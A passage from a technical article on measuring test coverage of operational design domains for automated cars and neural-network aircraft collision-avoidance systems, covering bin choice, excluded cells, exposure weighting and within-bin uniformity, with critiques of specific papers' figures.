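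If the range comes from the data instead, one extreme value can widen every bin. *Coarsening Bias from Variable Discretization in Causal Functionals* (2026), a statistics paper, describes this effect for a fixed number of equal-width bins. In one of its simulated samples, values run from −5.23 to 6.66, so each of the K bins is 11.89/K wide. Similarly, one recorded cloudburst of 200 mm/h would double the width of the rain bins from 25 to 50 mm/h.

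The equal-frequency method places the edges so that each bin holds the same number of data points. If the developers take the edges from the data they are scoring, every bin is full by construction. Per-attribute coverage is then 100% for almost any dataset and conveys nothing about gaps. (Joint coverage can still be low.)

Choosing the edges from a separate dataset avoids this circularity. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026), a study of software that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from images, divides distance into five bins, with edges taken from a calibration set. Each bin holds between 173 and 234 test images. A separate set helps less if it comes from the same source as the test set, because both will tend to lack the same rare conditions.

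Equal-frequency bins also divide those conditions coarsely. Suppose 90% of the car's recordings have rain below 2.5 mm/h. With four bins, all three inner edges lie below 2.5 mm/h, and the last bin runs from drizzle to 100 mm/h, so one recording in drizzle would cover it. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) argues that dividing parameters according to their distribution produces more realistic scenarios than equal spacing, but assumes that common scenarios matter more to the safety argument, and that rare and critical ones can drop out as a result.

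Engineers can instead put edges where conditions change physically, as Khastgir's rain classes do. *Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains* (Kaiser, Weber and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of visibility, with classes below 50 metres, 50 to 100, 100 to 200, 200 to 1,000 and above 1,000. It also describes measuring a continuous range by its length, without classes. Tests at every visibility from 200 to 1,000 metres cover 80% of the range from 0 to 1,000 metres by length, but only one of its four classes, or 25%. The classes give more weight to fog, where a difference of 50 metres matters most.

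The remaining option is to put edges where the system's performance changes. Suppose glare starts to blind the car's camera when the sun is below 15 degrees. The example grid has a bin from 10 to 20 degrees, so a test at 18 degrees covers that bin without any glare. Moving an edge to 15 degrees would separate conditions with glare from those without it. This is probably the best method for finding weaknesses, but developers must first know where performance changes, which they may learn only from the tests. That point can also shift with speed, the road's direction or a new camera. If a software update moves the edges, coverage before and after the update is no longer comparable. Kaiser and colleagues similarly note that comparing the sizes of two ODDs requires the same underlying list of attributes and values.

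### A case from aircraft collision avoidance

Stefani and colleagues measured bin coverage for two neural networks in their August 2026 paper. One, the vertical system, advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. The other, the horizontal system, advises a turn. They used 1.97 million rows of data from encounters they had simulated earlier for other purposes. They report coverage for each attribute separately, and the vertical system's joint coverage is far lower.

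| System | Attribute | Bins | Range utilization | Bin coverage | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Relative altitude | 100 | 92.96% | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| Vertical | Own vertical rate | 100 | 87.80% | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| Vertical | Time to closest approach | 100 | 374.85% | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Horizontal | Distance to intruder | 100 | 173.95% | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
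| Horizontal | Bearing of intruder | 100 | 100% | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
| Horizontal | Relative heading | 100 | 100% | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
| Horizontal | Intruder speed | 20 | 469.36% | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| Horizontal | Time to closest approach | 100 | 272.62% | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

Range utilization is the length of the interval the data span, divided by the length of the ODD's range. It can exceed 100% when data lie outside the ODD. In the vertical system, the ODD allows 0 to 40 seconds before closest approach, but the data span about 150 seconds and include rows from after the aircraft had passed each other. A high value is weak evidence of coverage, because just two rows at opposite ends of the range give 100%.

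Some of the bin coverage figures don't match the stated grid. Coverage of 100 bins has to be a whole percentage, but four of the attributes listed with 100 bins have fractional percentages. The figures for the two horizontal angles would fit a grid of 170 bins, with 169 and 162 filled. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so a reader can't reproduce these figures from the stated number of bins.

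The intruder's speed has only 20 bins because its range is narrow, from 845 to 868 feet per second. Stefani and colleagues argue that 100 bins would leave too few data points in each, and cite the rule that the expected count in each bin of a chi-squared test should be at least five. But if the target distribution is uniform, 500 rows inside the range would satisfy that rule for 100 bins, and the dataset is thousands of times larger. The coarser grid may still be sensible, since 100 bins would each be only 0.23 feet per second wide. But data that fill all 20 bins could fill as little as 20% of the 100 narrower ones, because one filled narrow bin is enough to fill the wide bin around it.

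A dataset can have data in nearly every bin and still be very uneven. For relative altitude, almost 90% of the bins contain data, but the KL divergence is about twice the 0.5 that the paper treats as a failure. Most of the data lie within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target is a bell curve spread across the whole range of ±2,800 feet. The mismatch may come as much from the target as from the data, since Stefani and colleagues chose the target by expert judgement and acknowledge that realistic encounters mostly involve small differences in altitude.

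Empty bins can also inflate the KL divergence. It would be infinite if a bin that should contain data under the target distribution had none, so the paper assigns such bins a probability of one in a million. An empty bin that should hold 1% of the data then adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001), or about 0.09, and six of them are enough for a failure. Stefani and colleagues use this effect to explain several of their high values, including the 1.12 for the intruder's bearing. But at most one of the 100 bearing bins can be empty, which would account for about 0.09, so the rest must come from unevenly spread data.

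### The bin-count sensitivity test

Stefani and colleagues varied the number of bins for time to closest approach in the vertical system to see how it affects the two tests of representativeness. They chose this attribute because its data are almost uniform, as the target requires, so a useful test should accept them at any number of bins.

The chi-squared test rejected the data at every bin count. Its p-value is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the data came from the target distribution. It was always many orders of magnitude below the usual limit of 0.05, and fell further as the number of bins rose. Cramér's V stayed below 0.1, the paper's limit for an excellent match, and stabilized as the bins became finer.

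The paper calculates V by dividing the chi-squared sum by the number of data points and taking the square root, which removes the effect of dataset size. In the earlier rain example, where the recordings had slightly too much dry weather, V is 0.033 for both 1,000 and 100,000 recordings.

The printed values of V don't seem to follow this definition. For small mismatches, the KL divergence is about half the square of V. The rain example fits, since half of 0.033² is close to the divergence of 0.0006 given earlier. For time to closest approach in the horizontal system, the divergence of 0.0019 implies a V of about 0.06, but the paper prints 0.0060. For distance to the intruder, the divergence implies a V of about 0.22, but the paper prints 0.0212.

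Both printed values are about ten times too small. An extra division by the number of bins minus one, before taking the square root, would explain this, because the square root of 99 is about 10. If the same error affected altitude, its correct V would be about 1.7, a clear failure rather than the paper's "good". The extra division would also lower V as the number of bins rises, helping it stay low in the sensitivity test. Time to closest approach would probably still pass without the extra division, because its divergence is tiny, but the test would be weaker evidence that V is independent of the bins.

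### Fixing the bins in advance

Stefani and colleagues require every bin to contain data before they consider how the data are distributed. They use the sensitivity test to set the number of bins, which "is not adjusted to satisfy this criterion".

The altitude data show why such a rule is necessary. They fail the requirement with 100 bins of 56 feet each, about ten of which are empty. Most of the empty bins are probably at the ends of the range, which the data don't quite reach. With ten bins of 560 feet each, every bin would very likely contain data, and altitude would pass without any new simulations.

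But the sensitivity test can't determine how many bins to use. It covered only one attribute, whose bins were all full, and it measured how V changes with the number of bins, not how coverage changes. V was low throughout, so the result doesn't favour 100 bins over 50 or 200. Nor can the test be used to set the bin width for altitude, which depends on how small a difference in height matters to the advice. The rule also already has an exception, because the intruder's speed was given a different number of bins for a separate reason.

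Fixing the number of bins doesn't fix their width either. In their April 2026 paper, Stefani and colleagues also analysed the vertical system with 1.97 million rows, but on a different grid:

| Attribute | April grid | Bin width in April | August grid | Bin width in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 100 bins over ±1,500 ft | 30 ft | 100 bins over ±2,800 ft | 56 ft |
| Own vertical rate | 32 bins over ±3,200 ft/min | 200 ft/min | 100 bins over ±3,200 ft/min | 64 ft/min |
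| Time to closest approach | 60 bins over 0–60 s | 1 s | 100 bins over 0–40 s | 0.4 s |

Altitude has 100 bins in both papers, but they are almost twice as wide in August. In April, the team chose a width slightly below the height of an Airbus A320 (about 39 feet), so that the grid could resolve altitude differences of about one aircraft's height. The August bins are too wide for that. A rule that prevents tampering would have to fix the range, edges, hit threshold and definition of a hit, and developers would have to record them before seeing the data.

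Even bins that developers choose in advance can favour one set of tests. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2026) used a language model to write simulated tests, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of a car. They measured coverage on five attributes, with 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 bins, and averaged the five scores. Their method scored 100%, compared with 68% for handwritten tests and 82% for tests from fixed templates.

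Their bins are lists of single values, such as 20, 25 and 30 km/h, and appear to be the settings from which their own generator builds its tests. A generator that uses each of its settings at least once scores 100% on such a grid, and nine tests would be enough to do this. The five attributes have 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, and the 1,024 tests can cover at most 6.8% of them. The comparison would be fairer on a grid that was not taken from any of the three methods.

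Publishing results for several grids is another safeguard, as an experiment outside safety testing shows. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (Reinke, Etcheverry and Oudeyer, 2019) compared five algorithms that search for varied patterns in a simulated grid of cells, similar to Conway's Game of Life. Each algorithm produced 5,000 patterns per run. To measure variety, the researchers described every pattern with 13 numbers, divided each number's range into 7 bins and counted how many of the 7^13 (about 97 billion) possible combinations the patterns occupied.

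They then repeated the scoring with other numbers of bins. The ranking of the algorithms mostly stayed the same, but it changed in some cases above ten bins per dimension. With bins that fine, each pattern fell into its own combination of bins, so two nearly identical patterns counted as two discoveries. The ranking began to follow how many patterns of a given type each algorithm had found, whether or not they differed much. The 60 random tests on the 960-cell grid have nearly the same problem, since they occupy 58 cells on average and the count reflects little beyond the number of tests.

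Reinke and colleagues used seven bins for their main results and also published the scores for the other choices. The example car's developers could do the same by reporting coverage on grids with half and twice as many bins per attribute. They should also shift the edges, because a small change in bin width can reverse the ranking of two test sets, as it did for the two teams' speeds.

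## Which combinations are counted and how much each one weighs

Even on a fixed grid, the coverage ratio depends on which cells the developers require their tests to cover and how much weight they give each one. They can remove combinations that cannot occur or that they judge harmless. They can also merge two attributes into one, hold an attribute constant, or keep every cell but give common ones more weight than rare ones. The cells they keep in the denominator are called the admissible cells.

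Suppose the example car will operate only in Stockholm. The sun there never rises more than about 54 degrees above the horizon, so the 24 cells with a sun elevation of 60 to 90 degrees are impossible, and 96 remain. If the car's software keeps its speed below 60 km/h in violent rain, the developers might also remove the 12 remaining cells that combine violent rain with higher speeds, which leaves 84. If their tests cover 80 of those, coverage is 95%, compared with 67% on the full grid.

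The first exclusion follows from astronomy, but the second assumes that the car recognises violent rain and slows down. An exclusion that assumes the system works properly can leave out cases in which it fails. If a faulty sensor misses the rain, for example, the car could drive through it at 110 km/h, a combination that nobody tested.

Merging attributes can shrink the grid much further. If the developers replace rain and sun with a single attribute, visibility, and give it three classes, the 120 cells become 18. The six tests from the first example, which covered 5% of the original grid, now cover 6 of 18 cells, or 33%. But drizzle with a low sun and heavy rain with a high sun might both fall under "reduced visibility". A test of either one would then count as covering both, although glare and a wet road cause different problems.

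In their April 2026 paper, Stefani and colleagues suggest merging attributes that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They advise developers to check each merge, for example by temporarily splitting the merged ranges and looking for dangerous behaviour that the coarser version missed. Their case study has only five attributes, none of which they merge in this way.

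### From 55 million cells to 76,416

The case study concerns VerticalCAS, the vertical collision-avoidance system from the previous section. It begins with this grid:

| Attribute | Range | Bins on the full grid | Bins on the reduced grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | ±1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
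| Time to closest approach | 0–60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine possible instructions | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. The dataset has 1.97 million rows, so it could cover at most 3.6% of them, even if every row fell in a different cell.

Giving the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory one bin each leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells. The intruder's vertical rate needs only one bin because the intruder always flies level in these simulations. The previous advisory is the instruction VerticalCAS gave one step earlier, which it uses to avoid switching instructions from moment to moment. It gets one bin because Stefani and colleagues wanted to check the system's advice for each encounter geometry, which doesn't include the previous advisory.

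The dataset now has about ten rows per cell on average, but the rows cover 6,455 cells, or 3.36% of the grid. If they were independent and evenly spread, they would cover almost every cell. The rows come from whole simulated flights, so they trace only narrow paths through the grid.

The team's much higher per-attribute figures from August aren't directly comparable, because the ranges and bins differ. Even on a single grid, bin coverage of 90%, 64% and 100% for the three attributes would show only that joint coverage is at most 58%, the product of the three.

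Stefani and colleagues then remove two groups of cells. The first contains encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come into conflict in the time left. They count a vertical gap of 100 feet as the threshold for a near mid-air collision. Since the intruder flies level, only the aircraft's own movement can close the gap, at no more than 3,200 ft/min, or 53.3 feet per second. In τ seconds the aircraft can therefore close at most 53.3τ feet. A conflict is possible only if the present gap is no larger than that distance plus the 100-foot threshold. The grid ends at 1,500 feet, so the limit is

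h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, so the analysis ignores an intruder 900 feet above. The limit reaches 1,500 feet when 53.3τ = 1,400, or τ ≈ 26 seconds. With more time than that, a conflict is possible from any altitude on the grid.

The second group contains diverging encounters, in which the aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. The vertical gap is growing, and Stefani and colleagues class these encounters as non-critical.

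They report only the combined effect of the two rules, but judging each cell by its midpoint reproduces their total exactly and shows what each rule contributes:

| Step | Cells left |
|---|---|
| Full grid | 55,296,000 |
| One bin each for previous advisory and intruder's vertical rate | 192,000 |
| Altitude limit | 152,832 |
| Removal of diverging encounters | 76,416 |

The dataset covers 2,001 of the final 76,416 cells, so coverage falls from 3.36% to 2.62%. Removing cells raises coverage only if the tests covered a smaller share of those cells than of the rest. Of the 6,455 covered cells, 4,454 (69%) were among those the rules removed. One likely reason is that VerticalCAS often worked, since an aircraft above the intruder moves into a diverging cell when it obeys an instruction to climb.

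The exclusions therefore didn't flatter the result. They did reduce the work that remained, from 185,545 empty cells to 74,415.

### Which exclusions are physics and which are judgement

The altitude limit follows from physics only if the intruder flies level and the aircraft never exceeds 3,200 ft/min. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, introduced VerticalCAS with vertical rates of up to 6,000 ft/min for both aircraft. At those rates the gap could close by 200 feet per second, and the limit would reach 1,500 feet at 7 seconds instead of 26. Stefani and colleagues say the formula must add both aircraft's maximum rates if the intruder can climb or descend. The exclusion is therefore valid only if the ODD also excludes intruders that climb or descend.

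Judging cells by their midpoints also removes slightly too many. For example, the cell with a gap of 120 to 150 feet and 0 to 1 second left has its midpoint at 135 feet and half a second, where the limit is 127 feet, so the rule removes it. But an aircraft 125 feet from the intruder with 0.9 seconds left, which is in the same cell, could still come within 100 feet. Keeping every cell that contains at least one such point would add 1,088 cells, or 1.4%.

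Removing diverging encounters is more questionable. Suppose the intruder is up to 30 feet above, the aircraft is descending at less than 200 ft/min, and 5 to 6 seconds remain before closest approach. The aircraft will descend by at most 20 feet in that time, so the vertical gap will be at most 50 feet. That is a conflict by the paper's threshold, but the rule removes the cell because the gap is growing. On this grid, the same is true of 210 removed cells, where an encounter that starts anywhere in the cell ends with a gap below 100 feet if the aircraft holds its vertical rate.

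Stefani and colleagues wrongly write that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, since it discards these cells. They also intend to keep level flight, but with 32 equal bins, a vertical rate of zero falls on the edge between the bins for slow climb and slow descent. The total implies that they remove half of the bins at each altitude, which seems to remove level flight either when the intruder is above or when it is below.

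Developers could fix most of this by removing a diverging cell only if the aircraft will be more than 100 feet apart at closest approach. Even that rule assumes that the aircraft keep diverging, which depends on the advice the system gives next. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes an unsafe reversal in which a collision-avoidance network first told the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, then to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more.

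Julian and Kochenderfer found a related problem when they allowed for pilots who take three seconds to respond. Suppose the intruder is just above the aircraft and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an older instruction to climb. The aircraft passes above the intruder, and the system may then reverse its advice. Repeated reversals made near collisions possible in their analysis, and a rule against multiple reversals removed the near collisions.

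A diverging aircraft is therefore safe only if the system doesn't turn it back towards the intruder. The exclusion assumes part of what the tests are supposed to establish, as does the rule about the car's speed in violent rain.

### Nine networks in one bin

Merging the previous advisories has a larger effect than either of these rules, because Julian and Kochenderfer trained a separate VerticalCAS neural network for each of the nine previous advisories. For example, one network chooses the next instruction after "do not climb" and another chooses it after "do not descend".

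Each network has three inputs: relative altitude, own vertical rate and time. Julian and Kochenderfer left out the intruder's vertical rate because they were studying level intruders. Holding that attribute constant therefore matches the networks' design, but reducing the previous advisory to one bin treats nine different networks as one.

On the reduced grid, a single row covers a cell, whichever network handled that row. In principle, developers could reach 100% with rows from the "clear of conflict" network alone, without running the other eight. Real simulations would use several networks, since each new instruction determines which network acts next, but developers couldn't tell from the coverage figure which networks had run, or where.

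If every network had to cover every admissible cell, there would be 9 × 76,416 = 687,744 combinations to cover. The existing data would cover between 0.29% and 2.62% of them, depending on how many networks had acted in each of the 2,001 covered cells. Some combinations might be impossible, because an advisory makes certain vertical rates likely and others unreachable. The developers could exclude those, but would need to justify each exclusion.

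The previous advisory would still matter if a single network were used. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) studied a related system that tells aircraft to turn left or right. They first trained a single network with the previous advisory as an input. After an instruction to turn gently right, this network favoured further right turns, which reduces reversals. They then replaced it with 45 smaller networks to save computing time, one for each combination of time value and previous advisory.

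Checking nine networks doesn't always take enough processing time to justify merging them. Julian and Kochenderfer divided their own version of the domain into 653,600 cells and used verification software to find which instructions each of the nine networks could output in each cell. This took 52.5 million queries but only 5.54 hours of processor time.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) also check their networks at every point of a discretized grid, and store the correct answer in a table wherever a network is wrong. Both methods query the network directly. Simulating whole flights takes much more computation per cell, so shortening the list of cells saves more computation in simulations than in direct queries. A developer could query all nine networks directly and keep the reduced grid for flight simulations.

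### Weighting cells by exposure

Removing a cell gives it a weight of zero and leaves the remaining cells equally weighted. Developers can instead weight each cell by its exposure, the share of real operation that takes place in it. Weighted coverage is the sum of the weights of the covered cells.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, describe a method of this kind, which builds on their earlier work. Each attribute has a probability density, a curve f(x) that is high where values are common and low where they are rare. The total area under the curve is 1. The share of driving between the values a and b is the area between them:

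Pr(a ≤ X ≤ b) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from a to b

Each interval has one representative test value, which contributes the interval's area to coverage. If the attributes are independent, a cell's weight is the product of its intervals' areas. Suppose 8% of the example car's driving takes place in moderate rain, 20% with the sun between 10 and 20 degrees, and 25% at 40 to 60 km/h. The cell combining these bins weighs 0.08 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.004, or 0.4%, compared with 1/120, or 0.83%, in an unweighted count. Unlike a count of hits, Weissensteiner and Stettinger's figure also depends on how well the car performs.

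They choose the test values by k-means clustering. The algorithm starts with k values, assigns each data point to the nearest one, moves each value to the average of its points, and repeats until the values settle. This reduces the average squared distance between the data and the test values. The total variance of an attribute is

V = W + B

where W is the average variance within the clusters and B is the variance between their centres. V is fixed by the data, so reducing W increases B. The chosen values are then close to the driving they represent and far from one another. A further step adjusts the clusters so that variance stays within a set limit, which is stricter for values with more exposure.

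Weissensteiner and Stettinger suggest 99.73% as a possible threshold for coverage. This is the share of a normal distribution that lies within three standard deviations of its mean. They say it is still meaningful for other distributions, because it always refers to 99.73% of the area under the curve. This explains what the threshold means, but not why it would be safe. If a car drives 400 hours a year, the remaining 0.27% is about one hour. For a fleet of 10,000 cars, it is about 10,800 hours a year in conditions that the tests don't represent.

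### Reporting resolution beside coverage

A developer could reach 100% weighted coverage with a single test by letting one value represent each attribute's whole range. Weissensteiner and Stettinger recognise this problem and give an example in which one company claims full coverage after coarse testing and another claims nearly full coverage after much finer testing. The second claim may be stronger, but readers can't tell that from the percentages alone.

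They therefore add a second criterion, based on the variance within the intervals. They compare it with the variance of an attribute whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If that range is cut into j equal parts, each part has a variance of 1/(12j²), so doubling the number of parts reduces the variance to a quarter. They then find how many equal parts would give the same variance as the actual tests, after weighting by exposure. A developer can then report both how much of the domain the tests represent and how finely they divide it.

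The quantity r = 1/j, which the paper calls "residual risk", measures how coarse the tests are. Weissensteiner and Stettinger say that their criteria don't give an overall accident probability.

They also sketch a rule that combines the two criteria:

required coverage = 1 − 1/(250r + 10)

The required coverage is 99.6% at r = 1, the coarsest value, and 93.3% at r = 0.02, which corresponds to 50 equal parts. It falls towards 90% as the tests become finer, so this rule never requires the 99.73% that they suggest elsewhere. They present it as a simplified illustration. A real rule should probably not let finer testing make up for lower coverage, because very fine testing on dry roads gives little evidence of whether the car can handle rain.

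Their worked example uses the INTERACTION dataset, a collection of recorded traffic movements. They chose one intersection and defined two scenarios there, in each of which another road user follows a particular route. From the recordings they estimated densities for that road user's speed, heading, position across the lane and starting time. They then calculated how many values of each attribute a tester needs with this information, and how many without it, for the same weighted variance:

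| Attribute | Scenario 1, with densities | Scenario 1, without | Scenario 2, with densities | Scenario 2, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Starting time | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Heading | – | – | 6 | 8 |
| Position across the lane | – | – | 6 | 7 |
| Heading and position together | 6 | 23 | – | – |
| Tests (product) | 108 | 644 | 648 | 2,688 |

The densities reduced the number of tests by 83% in the first scenario and 76% in the second. In the first, heading and position were strongly correlated, so the researchers estimated one joint density for both and needed six pairs of values. In the second, they treated heading and position separately and needed 6 × 6 = 36 pairs.

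These savings show that real traffic at the intersection is concentrated in a small part of the possible range, so a few well-placed tests are close to most of that traffic. They don't show that 108 tests would find as many failures as 644, because the comparison measured only variance. The larger set would include more tests of unusual speeds and headings, where an automated car may be most likely to fail.

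### Rare dangers and linked attributes

Rare conditions add almost nothing to weighted coverage, however dangerous they are. Suppose, as before, that violent rain makes up one thousandth of the example car's driving and that 90% of its driving falls in the driest rain bin. Two teams each leave 30 of the 120 cells untested:

| Cells left untested | Unweighted coverage | Coverage weighted by exposure |
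|---|---|---|
| All 30 with violent rain | 75% | 99.9% |
| All 30 in the driest rain bin | 75% | 10% |

Correct weighting shows that the second team has missed most ordinary driving. But it also lets the first team pass the 99.73% threshold without any tests in violent rain. If the car were a thousand times as likely to crash per hour in violent rain as in other conditions, about half of its crashes would happen in the 30 violent-rain cells.

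Weissensteiner and Stettinger reply that safety validation isn't meant to search for critical scenarios or edge cases. They consider that search crucial during development. But they note that edge cases depend on the system, and they want a coverage method that works for any manufacturer's car. They also argue that a search for failures can't support general statements about performance across the ODD.

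These are good reasons to keep the search for failures separate from the measurement of coverage. But a regulator deciding whether to approve the car still needs to know that nobody has tested it in violent rain. The method allows densities based on something other than frequency, so developers could give more weight to conditions in which a failure would cause more harm, but they would have to estimate that harm before testing. It would be simpler to report weighted and unweighted coverage together, with a list of the untested cells.

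Stefani and colleagues instead require data in every admissible cell, however unlikely. They concede that this can direct effort towards improbable conditions, and they would let developers filter out combinations with negligible probability if the certification authority agrees.

Weighting also becomes less accurate if developers assume that attributes are independent. Suppose 0.1% of all driving is in violent rain and 30% is faster than 80 km/h, but only 5% of driving in violent rain is that fast, because people slow down. Assuming independence, fast driving in violent rain would have a weight of 0.1% × 30% = 0.03%, six times its true share of 0.005%. Slower driving in violent rain would get 0.07% instead of 0.095%, about a quarter too little. The variance criterion has the same weakness, because it adds up the variances of the attributes, which is correct only if the attributes are uncorrelated.

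Weissensteiner and Stettinger say they assume independence only "for now", and that the method extends to several dimensions. The joint density in their first scenario supports this for two attributes. But their method can't yet restrict combinations of attributes, only single ones, so it could represent a speed limit that always applies but not one that applies only in rain.

### Where exposure data come from

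In their August 2026 paper, Stefani and colleagues rank the sources for each attribute's distribution. Developers should use representative real-world data if they have them, and otherwise data from a representative simulation. If neither exists, they can assume a standard distribution that makes physical sense, and failing that, rely on expert knowledge or existing standards. An attribute with none of these sources needs further investigation. Their own targets come from the lower half of this ranking because collecting representative data takes time.

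Recorded traffic is a good source for speeds and distances between vehicles. Examples include the INTERACTION recordings and the German motorway scenarios that de Gelder and colleagues used to measure coverage. Drone footage like this is less useful for weather, because drones seldom fly in heavy rain.

Developers can get data on weather and roads from public statistics. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute has built an online tool with information on 30 major US cities, including monthly weather, route types and crashes. According to NIST (2022), the US standards institute that funded the tool, it is meant to help users define an ODD and choose where to test a vehicle. Such statistics can show how often it rains in a city, but separate tables for weather and roads don't show how fast people drive there in the rain.

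Exposure also varies from place to place. If violent rain makes up 1% of driving in one city and 0.01% in another, a car with no tests in violent rain has at most 99% weighted coverage in the first and 99.99% in the second. With the same tests, the car would fail the 99.73% threshold in the first city but could pass it in the second. Exposure can also change over time. Weissensteiner and Stettinger expect the distributions to shift as automated vehicles become more common, because traffic will behave differently. Weighted coverage should therefore be reported with the place and period that its weights describe.

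Developers should also avoid estimating the weights from the recordings whose coverage they are measuring. If those recordings contain no violent rain, its estimated exposure is zero, and so is the weight of every cell that includes it. At a hit threshold of one, the result is always 100%, because a single recording covers a cell and cells without recordings have no weight.

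## When one passed test can stand for a whole bin

A developer who treats a covered cell as safe relies on within-bin uniformity, the assumption that if a system passes at one point in a bin or cell, it passes everywhere in it. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) examined this assumption for ordinary software in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. They call a group of inputs homogeneous if the program succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them. Testing by groups misses a fault when a group isn't homogeneous and the tester tries an input that works, but another input from the same group fails in use.

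### A braking test at 50 km/h

One of the example car's speed bins runs from 40 to 60 km/h. Suppose the developers test the car at 50 km/h on a dry road, and it detects an obstacle 20 metres ahead. It starts braking immediately and slows at a constant 6 m/s². A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car needs 16.1 metres to stop, so it passes the test with 3.9 metres to spare. At just under 60 km/h it needs 23.1 metres and would hit the obstacle at about 22 km/h. The highest safe speed is the square root of 2 × 6 × 20, which is 15.5 m/s or 55.8 km/h. The car fails at all higher speeds in the bin, which make up about a fifth of its range, but the whole bin counts as covered after the test at 50 km/h.

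Testing at several random speeds in the bin would probably reveal the problem. Ten such tests would all pass only about 9% of the time. More generally, if n random tests in a cell all pass, the developers can be 95% confident that the failing share of the cell is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a single passed test this limit is 95%, so one pass gives almost no information about the rest of the cell. The limit falls to 26% after ten passes, 5% after 59, and 1% after 299. Reaching 1% in each of the example car's 120 cells would take 35,880 passes.

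### How much margin clears a bin

Developers can learn more from a single test if they record how narrowly the car passed. Let m(x) be the safety margin at the value x of some attribute, so that the car passes when m(x) is positive. Suppose the developers know that the margin changes by at most L for each unit of x. If they test at the value t, the margin anywhere else in the bin is at least

m(t) − L × |x − t|

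Let r be the distance from t to the farthest point of the bin. The car then passes throughout the bin if

m(t) > L × r

In the braking example, the margin is the distance left between the stopped car and the obstacle. It shrinks by v/a metres for each extra m/s of speed. This rate is highest at the top of the bin, at 2.8 metres per m/s, or 0.77 metres per km/h. The bin's edges are 10 km/h from the tested speed, so the test needs a margin of more than 7.7 metres to clear the bin. It had only 3.9 metres, which is enough to clear speeds from about 45 to 55 km/h. If the car had detected the obstacle 30 metres ahead, the margin would have been 13.9 metres, and this one test would have cleared the whole bin.

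Developers can also avoid calculating L by testing at the most difficult end of the bin. Stopping distance always increases with speed, so a pass at 60 km/h, the top of the bin, would count for the whole bin. This works only if the developers know which end is the most difficult. For the sun's elevation, the worst glare may come from the middle of a bin, depending on the slope of the road and the angle of the camera.

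A cell with several attributes needs a larger margin. To get from the tested point to another point in the cell, one can change the attributes one at a time, and each change can use up some of the margin. The condition becomes

m(t) > L1 × r1 + L2 × r2 + ... + Ln × rn

For example, suppose the rain bin includes roads wet enough to reduce the car's braking deceleration from 6 to 5 m/s². The car then needs 19.3 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and its highest safe speed falls from 55.8 to 50.9 km/h. A test at 50 km/h at the dry end of the bin would show a margin of 3.9 metres, but the margin at the wet end is only 0.7 metres.

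The condition also fails if the margin can jump. At some combination of speed and water depth, tyres lose contact with the road and braking suddenly becomes much weaker. No finite L describes this, so developers should put a bin edge at the jump or test both sides of it.

### Why developers rarely know L for perception

Developers can calculate L for braking from an equation and check it on a test track. But the braking example assumes that the car detects the obstacle at 20 metres. In a real car, that distance may depend on a neural network that interprets camera images, and developers have no comparable equation for how rain or sunlight changes it.

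A system's performance may change abruptly within a bin. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), it is generally unclear whether the results of two similar tests also hold for the conditions between them, because object detectors can react very non-linearly to slight changes in conditions such as weather. Suppose a network detects an obstacle 20 metres away when the sun is at 15 degrees, but only 8 metres away when it is at 14 degrees. Then L, the maximum rate at which detection distance changes with sun angle, is at least 12 metres per degree. A test in the middle of a 10-degree bin is 5 degrees from each edge, so it would have to pass by more than 60 metres to show that the whole bin passes.

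A single point in the ODD corresponds to many images, so narrower bins don't fully solve this problem. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes an ODD as a coarse, high-level description of the world, while the network receives pixels. Two images taken at exactly 5 mm/h of rain, a sun elevation of 15 degrees and a speed of 50 km/h can differ in the colour of the car ahead, the texture of the road and the position of every raindrop on the lens. The network might detect the obstacle in one image and miss it in the other.

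Mori, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *The Inadequacy of Discrete Scenarios in Assessing Deep Neural Networks*, formalize and evaluate the step in which testers replace continuous parameters with separate test scenarios. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* also gives a formal description of this step. Each continuous range V_i becomes a finite set of values Ṽ_i, so the possible tests are the combinations

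Ṽ1 × Ṽ2 × ... × Ṽn

The tested points are only a small part of the original domain. Developers have to interpolate between them, inferring each untested result from nearby tests.

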